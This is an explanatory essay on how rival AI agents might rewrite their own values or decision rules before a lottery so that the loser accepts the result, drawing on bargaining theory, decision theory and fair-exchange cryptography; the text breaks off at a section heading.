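# Binding an AI agent to accept a lottery loss: timing and verification

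## Why would an agent change its values before a lottery?

Two parties who want the same prize can sometimes avoid a damaging fight by drawing lots for it, but the loser, left with nothing, may then do better by fighting anyway. Political scientists and economists treat this as a commitment problem because the parties can find a deal they all prefer to conflict, yet at least one will later have a reason to break it. One proposed remedy is for each party to change its goals before the lottery so that it will want to accept a loss. For people and governments this is mostly a figure of speech, but writers on artificial intelligence have taken it more literally because an AI agent is software that its developers, or perhaps the agent itself, can rewrite. Whether the remedy would work depends on when the agent makes the change, how a rival could check that the change is real, and whether anyone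 could reverse it.

An indivisible stake is a prize that only one party can hold and that loses its value if shared. The draw is the random event that decides who gets the stake. A fight is any contest for the stake that uses up resources or does damage, from sabotage to war. A party's fight payoff is what it expects to get from a fight on average, after subtracting what it loses by fighting. A party includes everyone and everything acting for one side: the agent, its copies, and any developer or state that controls them.

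### What a lottery saves

Wars are destructive, so both sides would do better to reach the same settlement without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational leaders from finding that settlement beforehand. He illustrated the puzzle with two players bargaining over $100. They can agree on a split, or they can go to war, in which case each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth an expected $30 to each player, and both are better off with any whole-dollar split that gives each at least $31.

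Now suppose that the prize can't be split, but the numbers stay the same. The prize is worth 100 to each side, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and each loses 20 by fighting, win or lose. The expected payoff from fighting is still 30 for each side. If they toss a fair coin for the prize instead, each side's expected payoff is 50. Both gain 20 because they avoid the losses from fighting. Both also do better with an unfair draw than with a fight, as long as each side's chance of winning the draw is between 30 and 70 percent.

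Fearon thought indivisible prizes were a logically sound but not very convincing explanation of war. His example was which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. He argued that most disputes have many dimensions and that states can pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. When only two outcomes exist, the parties could alternate or randomise. Mafia dons have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families and so avoided internal wars. Fearon attributed states' failure to do anything similar mostly to domestic politics. Having two candidates take turns as king of Spain would have violated too many conventions for anyone to propose it.

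Eleven years later, Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* that war is a wasteful way to allocate disputed territory even if the territory really is indivisible. In a war, state A gets the territory with probability p, state B gets it with probability 1 − p, and the fighting destroys some fraction d of its value, so A's payoff is p(1 − d). If the two states instead agree to award the territory to A with probability p, A's payoff is p, which is larger whenever fighting destroys anything. The same holds for B. More generally, any procedure for settling who gets the prize that wastes some of its value can be replaced by a lottery with the same odds and no waste, and both sides prefer the lottery. This is true even if the leaders enjoy risk, because the lottery offers them the same gamble as war without the damage.

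So Powell concluded that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. A deal that both sides prefer always exists, but the states may be unable to commit to it. He compared this to a contract dispute in which both litigants would rather go to arbitration than pay for a trial, provided that their chances are about the same either way. Arbitration does little good if the loser can ignore the ruling or go to court anyway.

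Two things can keep parties from agreeing to a lottery. The first is disagreement about who would win a war. Powell's reasoning depends on his assumption that both sides agree about the odds. In Fearon's example, if each of the two players is sure of winning, each values war at $80. When the prize is indivisible, a party that puts its chance of victory above 70 percent prefers war to a fair draw. The second is unwillingness to draw lots at all. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal literature, accept Powell's point about commitment but add that pride or ideology can rule out using a coin. They also cite Hassner's argument that disputes over sacred spaces admit no compromise because each side will accept only complete victory. The rest of the argument concerns parties who agree on the odds and would draw lots if they could trust the result.

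### Why the loser may still fight

Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* gives the example of two countries contesting an indivisible holy site. The countries might want to allocate it at random, but once the lottery has picked a winner, the loser has no reason to concede unless an earlier commitment holds it to the result. The post classes this as a case of inability to commit, along with the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is part of *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) about artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities or better).

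Before the draw, each side expects 50 from drawing lots, averaged over winning and losing, and 30 from fighting, so both prefer the draw. Afterward, the loser would get 0 by conceding but still expects 30 from fighting, so it has a reason to fight. The winner can work this out too. If the loser is sure to fight, both sides end up with 30 on average, just as if they had never drawn lots.

In general, let V be the value of the stake, p the loser's chance of winning a fight and c what the fight costs it. Fighting is worth pV − c and conceding is worth nothing, so

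**the loser concedes unaided only if pV ≤ c.**

Here the expected gain from fighting, pV, is 50 and the cost, c, is 20. For the loser to give up voluntarily, the cost of fighting would have to rise to 50, or its chance of winning would have to fall to 20 percent. Possession might help a little if the draw puts the winner inside the holy site and makes it easier to defend. But a loser whose chances dropped from 50 to 30 percent would still expect to gain 10 from an attack.

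Weighting the draw in favour of one side doesn't solve the problem, because a party that loses the draw gets 0 whatever its odds were. The odds of winning the fight do matter. If one side would win nine times in ten, the weaker side's payoff from fighting is 10 − 20 = −10, so it concedes without any help, but the stronger side's is 90 − 20 = 70, so it would fight. Both sides would concede only if pV ≤ c and (1 − p)V ≤ c, which together imply V ≤ 2c. With a stake of 100 and a cost of 20 each, 2c is only 40, so at least one party would fight after losing, whatever the odds. The problem is worst when c is small, because the draw saves each side only c, and the loser's temptation to fight, pV − c, grows as c shrinks.

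The condition also depends on what kind of cost a fight imposes. In Fearon's model, which the running example follows, each side bears its cost whether it wins or loses. In Powell's, the cost is damage to the prize, so only the winner bears it. At even odds, a fight that destroyed 40 percent of the stake would be worth the same 30 to each side. But in Powell's model, the loser of a draw has a reason to fight whenever it has any chance of winning and the fight wouldn't destroy the whole stake, because its expected payoff, p(1 − d)V, is above zero.

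The parties are also assumed to have nothing else to trade. If the winner could hand over something worth more than 30, the loser would do better to accept it than to fight, and the winner would still end up with well over the 30 that a fight would bring. This is Fearon's point about side payments again, and Baliga and Sjöström likewise tie the danger to cases where the prize is indivisible and the ability to make transfers is limited.

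*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) presents negotiation rules for software agents built by rival designers. In one case, one agent wants the white block on top of the black one and the other wants the reverse. Both can't be satisfied, so they negotiate over the weighting of a coin. If they settle on the weighting that maximises the product of their gains, they always choose even odds. The paper assumes that designers will build their agents to keep explicit public commitments, and that others can monitor this and, if necessary, enforce it. It also assumes that each negotiation stands alone, so a reputation for keeping one's word has no value. These simplifications are reasonable for a paper about bargaining protocols. Without the assumption that agents keep their commitments, however, the agent that loses the toss still has a plan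 for getting its blocks the way it wants them and a reason to carry it out.

### Three ways to make a loss stick

The parties need a credible commitment, a promise that others have good reason to believe the promiser will keep even when keeping it leaves the promiser worse off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts the devices that produce such promises into "soft" ones, which change a party's incentives, and "hard" ones, which remove options, as when an invading force burns its boats so that it cannot retreat. The options for a lottery over an indivisible stake are also of these two kinds.

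- The parties can make fighting unprofitable, so that pV ≤ c after all. In the example a penalty of 30 for any loser who attacks would be just enough, since it raises the cost of fighting from 20 to 50. The penalty has to be one that the loser cannot dodge.
- Someone else can enforce the result, as a court enforces an arbitration award. Dafoe and colleagues mention a trusted third party or central authority to which the agents hand over the decision. States mostly have no such authority above them, which is why Fearon and Powell worry about commitment in the first place.
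- The loser can want something different. If a party's goals or decision rule are such that it prefers to give up the stake after losing, it does not need a penalty or a policeman.

Value rewriting here means an agent deliberately changing its own goals or decision rule so that it will accept losing the draw. If this works, the agent acquires an acceptance disposition, a settled tendency to give up the stake after a loss even when fighting would be better by its old values. A party is bound if it will in fact accept a loss, and unbound if it will fight after losing.

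An agent uses its present values to decide, before the draw, whether to change them, and by those values the change can be worthwhile. Each party expects 30 if neither is bound and 50 if both are. In the half of cases where a bound agent loses the lottery, it gives up a fight worth 30, for an average loss of 15. In the half where it wins, it gets 100 because the rival is bound, instead of a fight worth 30, for an average gain of 35. The net gain is the same 20 that the lottery saved. The agent gains only from the rival's change and loses only from its own, so it has good reason to rewrite its values if doing so gets the rival to do the same, and otherwise has none.

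### Why software changes the picture

A head of state cannot reliably decide to stop caring about a holy site, let alone show a rival that this has happened. AI agents might be different because of how developers build them. Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the network does well on its training tasks. Developers can then continue training on new material chosen to bring out a particular behaviour, which is known as fine-tuning. This changes the weights slightly but may change the model's behaviour considerably. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, so a developer can give someone else an exact copy to examine. However, the developer may still have the file from before the change.

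Clifton sees grounds for optimism in this, but has reservations. AGIs could make copies of themselves and let their counterparts inspect the copies until satisfied about which commitments are in place. Or they could build a successor system whose goal is to act according to a treaty. But early AGIs may be opaque to one another, and an agent that takes time to design a more transparent successor may fall behind a rival that doesn't. AGIs could also become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can modify themselves or inspect an opponent's internals. Early systems would then be little better than humans at keeping a bargain. It may also take too much computation to verify that a very complex agent has disclosed everything that matters.

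Clifton is also unsure that a partial improvement in commitment ability would help. It could embolden agents to commit to carrying out threats, and it could lead them into incompatible commitments, where each has bound itself to accept only certain settlements and no settlement is acceptable to both. In the holy-site case, an agent able to bind itself to accept a lost draw could presumably also bind itself to fight unless it gets the site outright. If both countries' agents did that, neither would agree to a draw.

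## What would the agent change in itself?

An agent that judges everything by its present goals will normally want to keep them. If a machine wants only paperclips and someone offers to make it want thumbtacks instead, it will compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and its current goal will almost always lead to more. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, accept this reasoning and look for exceptions.

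Miller and colleagues describe an agent's goals by its utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. They argue that an agent should change this function if and only if it expects to do better by the old one. Usually, this requires that the agent care how others will treat it and that those others be able to observe at least part of its utility function. In the running example, each agent stands to gain 20 by its old values if both sides honour the lottery. An agent that could certainly seize the stake without losing anything would gain nothing by changing, and Miller and colleagues think that an AGI that quickly became the most powerful agent around would probably leave its goals alone. If the rival can't observe the change, the rival will act the same way whether or not the agent changes.

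The agent can't simply keep its old values and accept a lost draw, because with those values it would fight after losing. By definition, no behaviour scores higher on the old utility function than the best behaviour under that function. But Miller and colleagues argue that the best behaviour sometimes includes changing the function, because others respond to the function itself. In their extreme case, a villain with a brain scanner threatens to destroy everything you value unless you change what you value. The rival in a lottery is in a milder version of the villain's position, since it wants to know what the agent would do after losing.

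The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls a plan rationally choosable if an agent picking among whole plans could rationally pick it, and rationally implementable if the agent could rationally follow it at each point where it has to choose. In the example, "draw lots, and concede if you lose" is choosable for both parties as long as each expects the other to stick to it, but it isn't implementable, because the loser does better by fighting. The agent has to change something in itself to make the plan implementable.

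Economists and philosophers had this idea long before anyone applied it to software. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a purely self-interested person would want a conscience. Blushing when lying is a disadvantage at the time, but a known blusher has a great advantage wherever people need to trust each other. In Frank's model, people end up with tastes that bind them to actions they will later find unattractive. The philosopher David Gauthier made a related argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared people who break agreements whenever they would gain from it with people who keep agreements if they expect the other side to do the same. If others can often, though not always, tell the two types apart, the agreement-keepers can come out ahead because they get into profitable arrangements that exclude the others.

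*The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) gives an example in which two players each get 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 11 and leaves the other with 0. With ordinary preferences, both defect. If each player instead treats 10 and 11 as equal, neither gains by defecting against a cooperator, so cooperation is stable. The players choose which payoffs to treat as equal, and the paper judges that choice by the original payoffs, as Miller and colleagues do. The result holds if each player is likely enough to notice when the other switches to different preferences. If the chance of noticing is close to zero, the players get the same outcomes as with ordinary preferences.

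Treating a range of payoffs as equally bad would barely work for a lottery, because it would leave the loser indifferent between fighting and conceding. A loser that fights ends up with 80 if it wins the fight and −20 if it doesn't, so it would have to treat everything from −20 to 80 as equally bad to lose its reason to fight. Four other changes would give it a positive reason to concede or take the choice away.

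### A penalty on fighting after a fair loss

The agent could keep its goals and add a large penalty for fighting after it has lost a fair draw. Miller and colleagues propose nearly the same change for promises. In their example, an AGI promises to reward Alice if she treats it well, but once she has done so, it has no reason to give the reward. Alice expects this, so she treats it badly. The AGI would do better if it could visibly give itself a strong dislike of breaking its word. They add that once everyone knows an agent can do this, failing to do it looks like a sign of dishonesty.

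The agent would add a penalty F for fighting after a loss to its own preferences. Fighting is then worth 30 − F and conceding is worth 0, so the agent concedes if F is greater than 30. In general, F has to exceed pV − c. The penalty in the previous section came from outside, and the loser might dodge it. This one is part of what the agent wants, so it applies even if nobody is watching.

Thirty is the minimum, because the loser's prospects may improve after the draw. If it discovers a weakness in the winner's defences that raises its chance of victory to 90 percent, fighting is worth 70 and a penalty of 31 won't deter it. A penalty above 80 is enough even if the loser is certain to win, as long as fighting still costs 20.

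The agent should not make F enormous, even though an agent that always concedes never incurs it. The penalty applies only after a fair draw, and the agent may not be sure the draw was fair. If it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the draw was fair, the expected penalty for refusing to concede is only 60 percent of F, so F has to be above 50 to make it concede. With F at 300, the agent concedes unless it thinks that chance is below 10 percent, so a rival who knew this could rig the draw carelessly and still get the stake.

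The other weakness of a penalty is that the agent still wants the stake just as much. In *Buy-in Before Randomization* (2022), a parent describes flipping a coin to decide which child has their hair washed second. The loser then raises objections that no one had mentioned before the flip, such as having gone first last time or having longer hair. The parent therefore won't flip until both children agree to accept the result without fussing and to take a time-out if they do fuss. An agent with a penalty would likewise have strong reason to look for a form of sabotage that doesn't quite count as fighting, or for grounds to call the draw unfair, and it would probably be better at this than a child.

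### Caring about the rival's goal

The agent could instead come to want the rival to have the stake. Suppose it gives weight w to the rival's original goal and 1 − w to its own. If it concedes, it gets nothing by its own goal and the rival gets 100, so conceding is worth 100w. If it fights, each side expects 30, so fighting is worth 30 whatever w is. An agent that loses the lottery therefore concedes if w is greater than 0.3.

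The weight w also has an upper limit. A winner values keeping the stake at 100(1 − w) and giving it away at 100w, so if w is above 0.5 it would rather give the stake away. If the rival had made the same change, it would try to give the stake back. The useful range for w is therefore between 0.3 and 0.5.

Both limits make sense in the general case. With a chance p of winning the fight and a cost c to each side, the loser concedes if

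**w > ½ − c/(2pV).**

If the loser had a 90 percent chance of winning a fight, the threshold would be about 0.39, and if it were certain to win, 0.4. A weight between 0.4 and 0.5 would therefore keep the loser from fighting whatever its odds. But the threshold rises toward one half as the losses from fighting shrink. If each side lost only 2 by fighting, the weight would have to be above 0.48 at even odds, which leaves little room for error.

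The dispute disappears if each agent gives half weight to the other's goal. Each then values the outcome at 50 whoever holds the stake, and only the damage from fighting is left to avoid. Miller and colleagues describe an alliance like this between a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser. Each gives half weight to both goals because it expects this to produce more paperclips and more thumbtacks.

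Miller and colleagues also show how this can go wrong. The two allies meet a more powerful agent that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new, shared utility function, the deal is worth taking because the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The agent that started out wanting only paperclips now wants to get rid of them, and it chose every step voluntarily. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have included a clause in the original change, refusing any further change that would be a loss by its first goal. In a lottery, though, this clause would allow the loser to stop caring about its rival, since by its first goal a fight worth 30 is better than nothing, so the rival would have good reason to object to the clause.

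A more immediate danger is that a rival who knows the agent's weight can skip the lottery and take the stake. An agent with a weight of 0.4 values conceding at 40 and fighting at 30, both before and after the draw, so it will concede. By its old values, it has gone from an expected 30 to nothing.

### A ban on fighting

The agent could adopt a rule that it does not fight, whatever the payoffs. This ban has no threshold to get wrong, and it holds even if the loser's odds improve or the stake turns out to be worth ten times as much, because the agent never compares fighting with accepting the loss. It is closer to removing the option to fight than to changing anyone's incentives. Miller and colleagues expect many AGIs to move toward utility functions that others can easily check from their code. A flat ban seems easier to check than a balance between two goals, at least in a program that states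 its rules explicitly.

A ban on all fighting, however, would make winning worthless, because an agent that won the draw couldn't defend the stake and would lose it to any rival prepared to attack. The ban therefore has to cover only fights for a stake that the draw has awarded to the other side, and someone has to decide what the draw awarded and whether it was fair. A penalty raises the same questions of definition, but it lets the agent weigh how likely it is that the draw was rigged, which an all-or-nothing ban doesn't.

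### Acting on the plan made before the draw

The last option changes how the agent decides, but not its goals. After the loss, the agent works out what plan it would have chosen before the draw and carries that out, rather than doing what would be best at that point.

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) illustrates what this requires with a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than hand it to either one. Benjamin loses the flip. He points out that she still prefers a coin flip to giving the treat to Abigail, and asks her to flip again. She refuses, telling him that he had his chance.

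Benjamin has a point if only the future matters. Abigail is about to get the treat for certain, and his mother said she preferred a coin flip to that. To refuse him a second flip, his mother has to count the chance he has already had. A loser who wants to fight is in effect asking for a second flip, at even odds and a cost of 20 to each side. To accept the first result, the loser also has to count the chance it has already had.

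Benjamin's mother imposes a loss on someone else, which is easier than accepting one's own. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, apply the idea to the person who loses. A random device offers a player either a whole pie or none of it, and if she rejects the offer, nobody gets anything. A player who cares about the fairness of the procedure accepts getting none because she had an even chance of getting all of it. Trautmann and Wakker expect this to be hard, because people see the whole lottery beforehand but only the bad outcome afterward.

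Trautmann and Wakker distinguish two ways of sticking to the plan: setting up a commitment device in advance, and what the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice, in which the agent follows through without any device. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains that a resolute agent has to give up separability, the principle that each decision depends only on what can still happen. It then can't find its best plan simply by the usual method of starting with the last decision and working backward. Resolute choice looks less demanding if an agent and its later self are treated as two players in a game. They share some interests and can't hide their intentions from each other, which should make it easier for them to cooperate than it is for rivals.

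Some writers on decision theory go further and argue that a well-designed agent would behave this way from the start. The best-known example is Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an imaginary being known to be honest and able to predict people's choices, tosses a coin that comes up tails, then asks you for $100. It tells you that if the coin had come up heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Once the coin has landed, paying gets you nothing. Before the toss, however, being someone who pays is worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), compared with nothing for someone who refuses.

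An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best from this earlier standpoint, even after it learns how the coin landed. It would pay Omega, and it would also concede a lost draw if its willingness to do so made the rival willing to concede too. Conceding after a loss corresponds to paying the $100, and the rival's concession after a win corresponds to the $10,000. The average gain is the same 20 as before. On this view, an updateless agent doesn't need to rewrite its values before a lottery, because accepting the result is already the best policy by its existing values.

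A sceptical commenter in *Does this particular thought experiment really have any practical application?* asked what in the real world would reward anyone for being willing to pay Omega. A fairly good answer is a rival that can inspect an agent before a draw and will honour the result only if the agent would too. The weakest point in this argument is that the rival has to find out what kind of agent it faces, whereas the thought experiment simply assumes Omega's prediction and honesty. If the rival will concede after a loss regardless, the agent's best policy, judged before the draw, is to fight if it loses. It then gets 100 when it wins and 30 when it loses, an average of 65, against 50 for conceding. An updateless agent that its rival can't inspect will therefore fight.

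Being updateless doesn't remove the need for verification. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni counts changes to an agent's values or decision theory as commitments. He sets aside the claim that updateless agents don't need commitments, and treats the decision to become updateless as itself a commitment. This seems right for the lottery, because a rival has as much reason to doubt an agent's claim to be updateless as its claim to have a penalty of 80, and an agent that didn't start out updateless would have to rewrite itself to become so.

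### What the disposition should depend on

An agent that will accept any loss to anyone is easy to exploit. Suppose it always concedes after losing a draw, but its rival is not bound to do the same. When the agent loses the draw, it gets nothing. When it wins, the rival fights, and the agent's expected payoff is 30. Its average is therefore 15, half of what it would get by fighting from the start. If the agent will also concede without a draw, as with the weight of 0.4, the rival can win without one.

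The remedy is an acceptance disposition that applies only if the rival has one too. If each party can see what kind of agent the other is and they go ahead with a fair draw, the expected payoffs to an agent, by its old values, are:

| The agent | Rival always accepts a loss | Rival accepts only if the agent would | Rival never accepts a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts a loss | 50 | 50 | 15 |
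| Accepts only if the rival would | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Never accepts a loss | 65 | 30 | 30 |

The conditional agent does at least as well as the agent that always accepts, and it loses nothing when it meets an unbound rival. More importantly, it removes the rival's reason to stay unbound. An agent that never accepts a loss gets 65 against a rival that always concedes but only 30 against a conditional one, when it could get 50 by binding itself. This assumes that the agents can see each other's dispositions. A conditional agent that mistakes an unbound rival for a bound one gets 15, the same as an agent that always accepts.

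Both models of AI bargaining above include conditions of this kind. Miller and colleagues imagine AGIs that signal an intention to cooperate through their utility functions, provided the other side sends the same signal. In DiGiovanni's model, each agent commits to a program that takes information about the other's program as an input, so neither has to choose between making rigid demands and giving in to whoever commits first. If each agent will accept a loss only if the other will, the conditions may be circular, because both accepting and both fighting are consistent with them. It also matters who makes the change first.

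The other condition is that the draw was fair. If the agent accepted any draw, its rival would have reason to load the coin. If it accepted any draw it preferred to a fight, meaning any chance of winning above 30 percent, it could expect a shrewd rival to offer 31, so it has some reason to insist on even odds. Insisting on more is risky. Miller and colleagues describe two agents dividing $100. An agent that can't bear to get less than 80 percent will probably get it, but if both agents are built that way, neither gets anything. Similarly, if each party to a lottery will accept a loss only when it had at least a 60 percent chance of winning, no coin will satisfy both, and they will fight for an expected 30 each.

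The parties can avoid some disputes over fairness by checking the procedure before the draw. Neither yet knows which of them will want to complain, so both have reason to look for flaws honestly. If their dispositions to accept the result depend on whether the procedure passed that check, and not on what the loser thinks of it afterward, the loser will have much less to argue about.

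## Why must the change be finished before the draw, and who goes first?

An agent gains 20 on average from a lottery that both sides will honour. That average combines an even chance of getting 100 with an even chance of getting nothing, so it appeals only to an agent that doesn't yet know which it will get. The parties therefore have to act in this order:

1. They agree on the odds and on what will count as a fair draw.
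2. Each changes itself so that it will accept a loss.
3. Each checks the other's change.
4. They hold the draw.
5. The loser gives up the stake.

If the agents hold the draw before either changes, and agent A loses to agent B, A has no reason to change, because conceding gets it nothing and a fight is still worth 30. Before the draw, A could have changed in return for B doing the same. Now that B has won, it would willingly adopt an acceptance disposition, since it would give up nothing by doing so. But this would be worth nothing to A, because B will never need to accept a loss. A promise by both agents beforehand to change after losing doesn't help, because the loser would have the same reason to break that promise as to break a promise to concede.

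Verification must also happen before the draw. An agent that learns in time that its rival is unbound can call off the deal and fight for 30, but one that finds out only when the rival attacks averages 15.

The parties should set the odds first, because the changes have to refer to a particular draw and because any disagreement about who would win a fight is better discovered before either party has altered itself. Setting the odds may itself require a commitment. Clifton describes a country that can't reveal its military strength, which would let the two sides hold a lottery with matching odds, without also revealing a secret technology. It discloses both on condition that its rival commits not to use what it learns about the technology against it.

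### A draw that neither side can foresee

An agent that can predict it will lose the draw is in the position of the loser above and has no reason to change. The same applies to partial knowledge. An agent that puts its chance of winning the draw at 25 percent expects 25 from drawing and 30 from fighting, so it will fight.

If A can predict the draw, it will agree to it only when it is going to win, so B should take A's agreement as a sign that B is going to lose. If B thinks there is a 50 percent chance that A can predict the result, A's agreement lowers B's estimate of its own chance of winning from 50 to 33 percent, which is still better than fighting. If B thinks that chance is 60 percent, its estimate of winning falls below 29 percent and it should refuse. This is a practical worry with software because computers usually generate "random" numbers by a fixed calculation from a starting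 value, and anyone who knows the starting value can repeat the calculation.

If neither party trusts the other's coin, they can try to make one together by exchanging messages. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that two computers can't do this perfectly. If one stops replying partway through, the other still has to produce a result. Before any messages, the results the two would produce alone are independent, and by the end they match. Somewhere in between, one computer can detect which result is becoming more likely and quit if it is unfavorable, which biases the other's result. In a procedure with r rounds of messages whose results would otherwise always match, one side can always shift the odds by at least 1/(8r + 2), which is about 1.2 percentage points with ten rounds and about 0.12 with a hundred.

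This is a small problem for the lottery, since each party accepts any chance above 30 percent. Cleve also described a procedure that limits the bias, assuming neither side can break the encryption. The computers generate many random bits one after another and take the majority. Quitting disturbs only one bit, which matters only if the count was very close, so the possible bias is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds.

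The more serious problem is that in a real lottery, a party that sees it is about to lose might quit, claim that no draw took place, and keep its 30. The disposition to accept a loss therefore has to cover draws that the loser abandoned. A rule that whoever stops replying has lost would give each side a reason to cut the other's connection. It would be simpler to use a public event that both can watch and neither can influence, such as the weather on an agreed date, as long as neither side is much better at forecasting it.

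### Deals that depend on not knowing

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agreements between states. It argues that some deals are possible only while the parties are ignorant of the outcome, just as a homeowner can insure against a lightning strike only before it happens. This is an objection to the common view that humanity should put off binding long-term agreements until it understands the world better.

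In the essay's main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in AI so large that the leader can take nearly all future resources. Each controls 10 units of resources now. The winner would end up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. The essay assumes that each country values every tenfold increase in its resources equally, whether from 10 units to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. On that assumption, the gamble is worth the same to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each 5,000.

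The surplus from a deal is what remains after each side gets just enough to prefer the deal to the gamble. At even odds, the surplus is 98 percent of the total. It falls to 60 percent if one country has a 90 percent chance of winning, and to about 9 percent if that chance is 99 percent. Both sides would still prefer some deal to the gamble, but the terms would heavily favor the likely winner.

Forethought also argues that the parties should expect the surplus to shrink if they wait, whatever the odds are now. If both estimate the odds sensibly, neither can expect them to move in a particular direction. But the odds will probably move, and a move away from even odds reduces the surplus more than an equal move toward them would increase it. The side that is ahead has some reason to hold out for better terms, but the side that is behind can offer it a larger share to settle now, drawn from the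 surplus that waiting would destroy.

Not all of this applies when the stake is indivisible. In Forethought's example, the gain comes from replacing a gamble with a certainty. A lottery is still a gamble, so the parties gain only the 40 they would together have lost by fighting. That gain is the same at any odds, as long as both sides would be willing to fight. The deadline comes more suddenly. Once one side's chance of winning a fight rises above 70 percent, it won't accept an even draw, though it might accept a weighted one. Above 80 percent, the weaker side would rather give up than fight, so the stronger side has no reason to offer a draw. Rivals who are nearly even now can therefore wait without losing anything, but they may not know how long they have.

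Forethought is less confident about enforcement. Sanctions and a bad reputation mean little to a state that expects to end up with almost everything. The essay considers having both sides grow in step, so that neither can gain a decisive lead and each can punish small violations. It also considers agreements that expire and are renegotiated, but the parties might race for a stronger bargaining position as the expiry date approached. The third option it considers is for each side to install AI systems that would damage it if it broke the deal, though it could be hard for a rival to confirm that such a system works as described. Forethought is unsure whether a deal between great powers could hold, but is more hopeful than not.

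The main risk of early deals, according to the essay, is that people will make them before they are wise enough. One safeguard it suggests is voiding a deal if someone later judges that it was a mistake from the start. That would be dangerous in a lottery because the loser always has a reason to argue that the deal was a mistake, so any such review would have to finish before the draw.

### What the first to change risks

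If A makes itself accept any loss, B does not, and the draw goes ahead, A expects 15 and B expects 65, as in the earlier table. B therefore prefers to leave its values alone. A can work this out in advance and won't go first. B won't go first either, so they end up fighting, and each expects 30. Binding only one party would avoid some of the damage, raising their combined expectation from 60 to 80, but the unbound party would gain 35 and the bound party would lose 15.

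*Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, surveys methods for a closely related problem in computer science, swapping electronic items between two parties who don't trust each other. A swap is fair if a party that follows the rules can't end up giving away its item without receiving the other's. Two parties can't trade digital items at exactly the same time, because sending anything takes time and either party can stop partway. A party that is still waiting also can't tell whether the other has quit or the network is slow.

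No general procedure can guarantee complete fairness without a third party that both sides trust, as *Optimistic Fair Exchange with Multiple Arbiters* (2010) notes in its introduction. Roughly, one side always gets what it wanted first and can then stop. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that fair exchange is impossible even with synchronous communication, where messages arrive within known time limits, unless there is some participant that everyone can trust in advance.

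Two agents rewriting their values are also making an exchange, since each gives the other its willingness to lose. A digital file is useful as soon as it arrives, and the recipient can keep a copy, but A's willingness to lose helps B only if they hold the draw and A loses. If A changes first, it is therefore at risk only if the draw can go ahead before B has changed.

### Keeping the option to refuse

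*Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017) studies games in which players take turns permanently giving up some of their options before they play. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, this does not lead to mutual cooperation. If one player gives up defecting, the other has no reason to follow, because it can now defect against a rival that must cooperate.

They then add a third option, called Painful. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. If one plays Painful against a defector, both get 0.5. Suppose the first player gives up defecting. If the second player doesn't follow, the first will play Painful, because 0.5 is better than 0, and both will get 0.5. If the second follows, both cooperate and get 3. So the second player will follow, and the first can safely go first.

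In the lottery, refusing to draw can serve the same purpose as Painful. A changes itself to accept a loss in an agreed draw but won't enter the draw until it has checked that B has changed too. If B doesn't change, A refuses to draw, they fight, and each expects 30. If B changes, they draw and each expects 50. So B has good reason to change, and A loses nothing by going first.

For this to work, A has to be able to stop the draw. If the parties use a public event on a fixed date, they must agree that it won't count unless both confirm beforehand. The change also has to leave A as able to fight as before. If A showed its good faith by destroying its weapons, its threat to fight would be weaker and B would have less reason to follow. Most importantly, A has to be able to tell whether B has really changed, and how sure it has to be depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

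The refusal can be part of the change if A's disposition is conditional on B's. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) reviews this approach for AI agents that learn to negotiate. Conditional commitments can make mutual cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they require agents to reveal their strategies or source code. According to the paper, revealing them may be impractical, and the agents' commitments may be incompatible in practice. Programs that can prove things about each other's code may be able to get around the circularity of such conditions.

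*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers a simpler version in which each player announces that it won't take a certain action if the other makes the matching commitment. Each can check afterward whether the other kept its word, without reading its code. For a lottery, this check alone comes too late, because the winner would learn only when the attack began that the loser wasn't bound. It helps only if breaking the promise also brings a penalty that the loser can't avoid.

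If both changes were reversible until a deadline, either party could back out if the other did, but whoever acted last could undo its change too late for the other to respond. The parties would still have to become bound at the same moment, and proofs about fair exchange show that they cannot guarantee this without outside help.

### Using an intermediary

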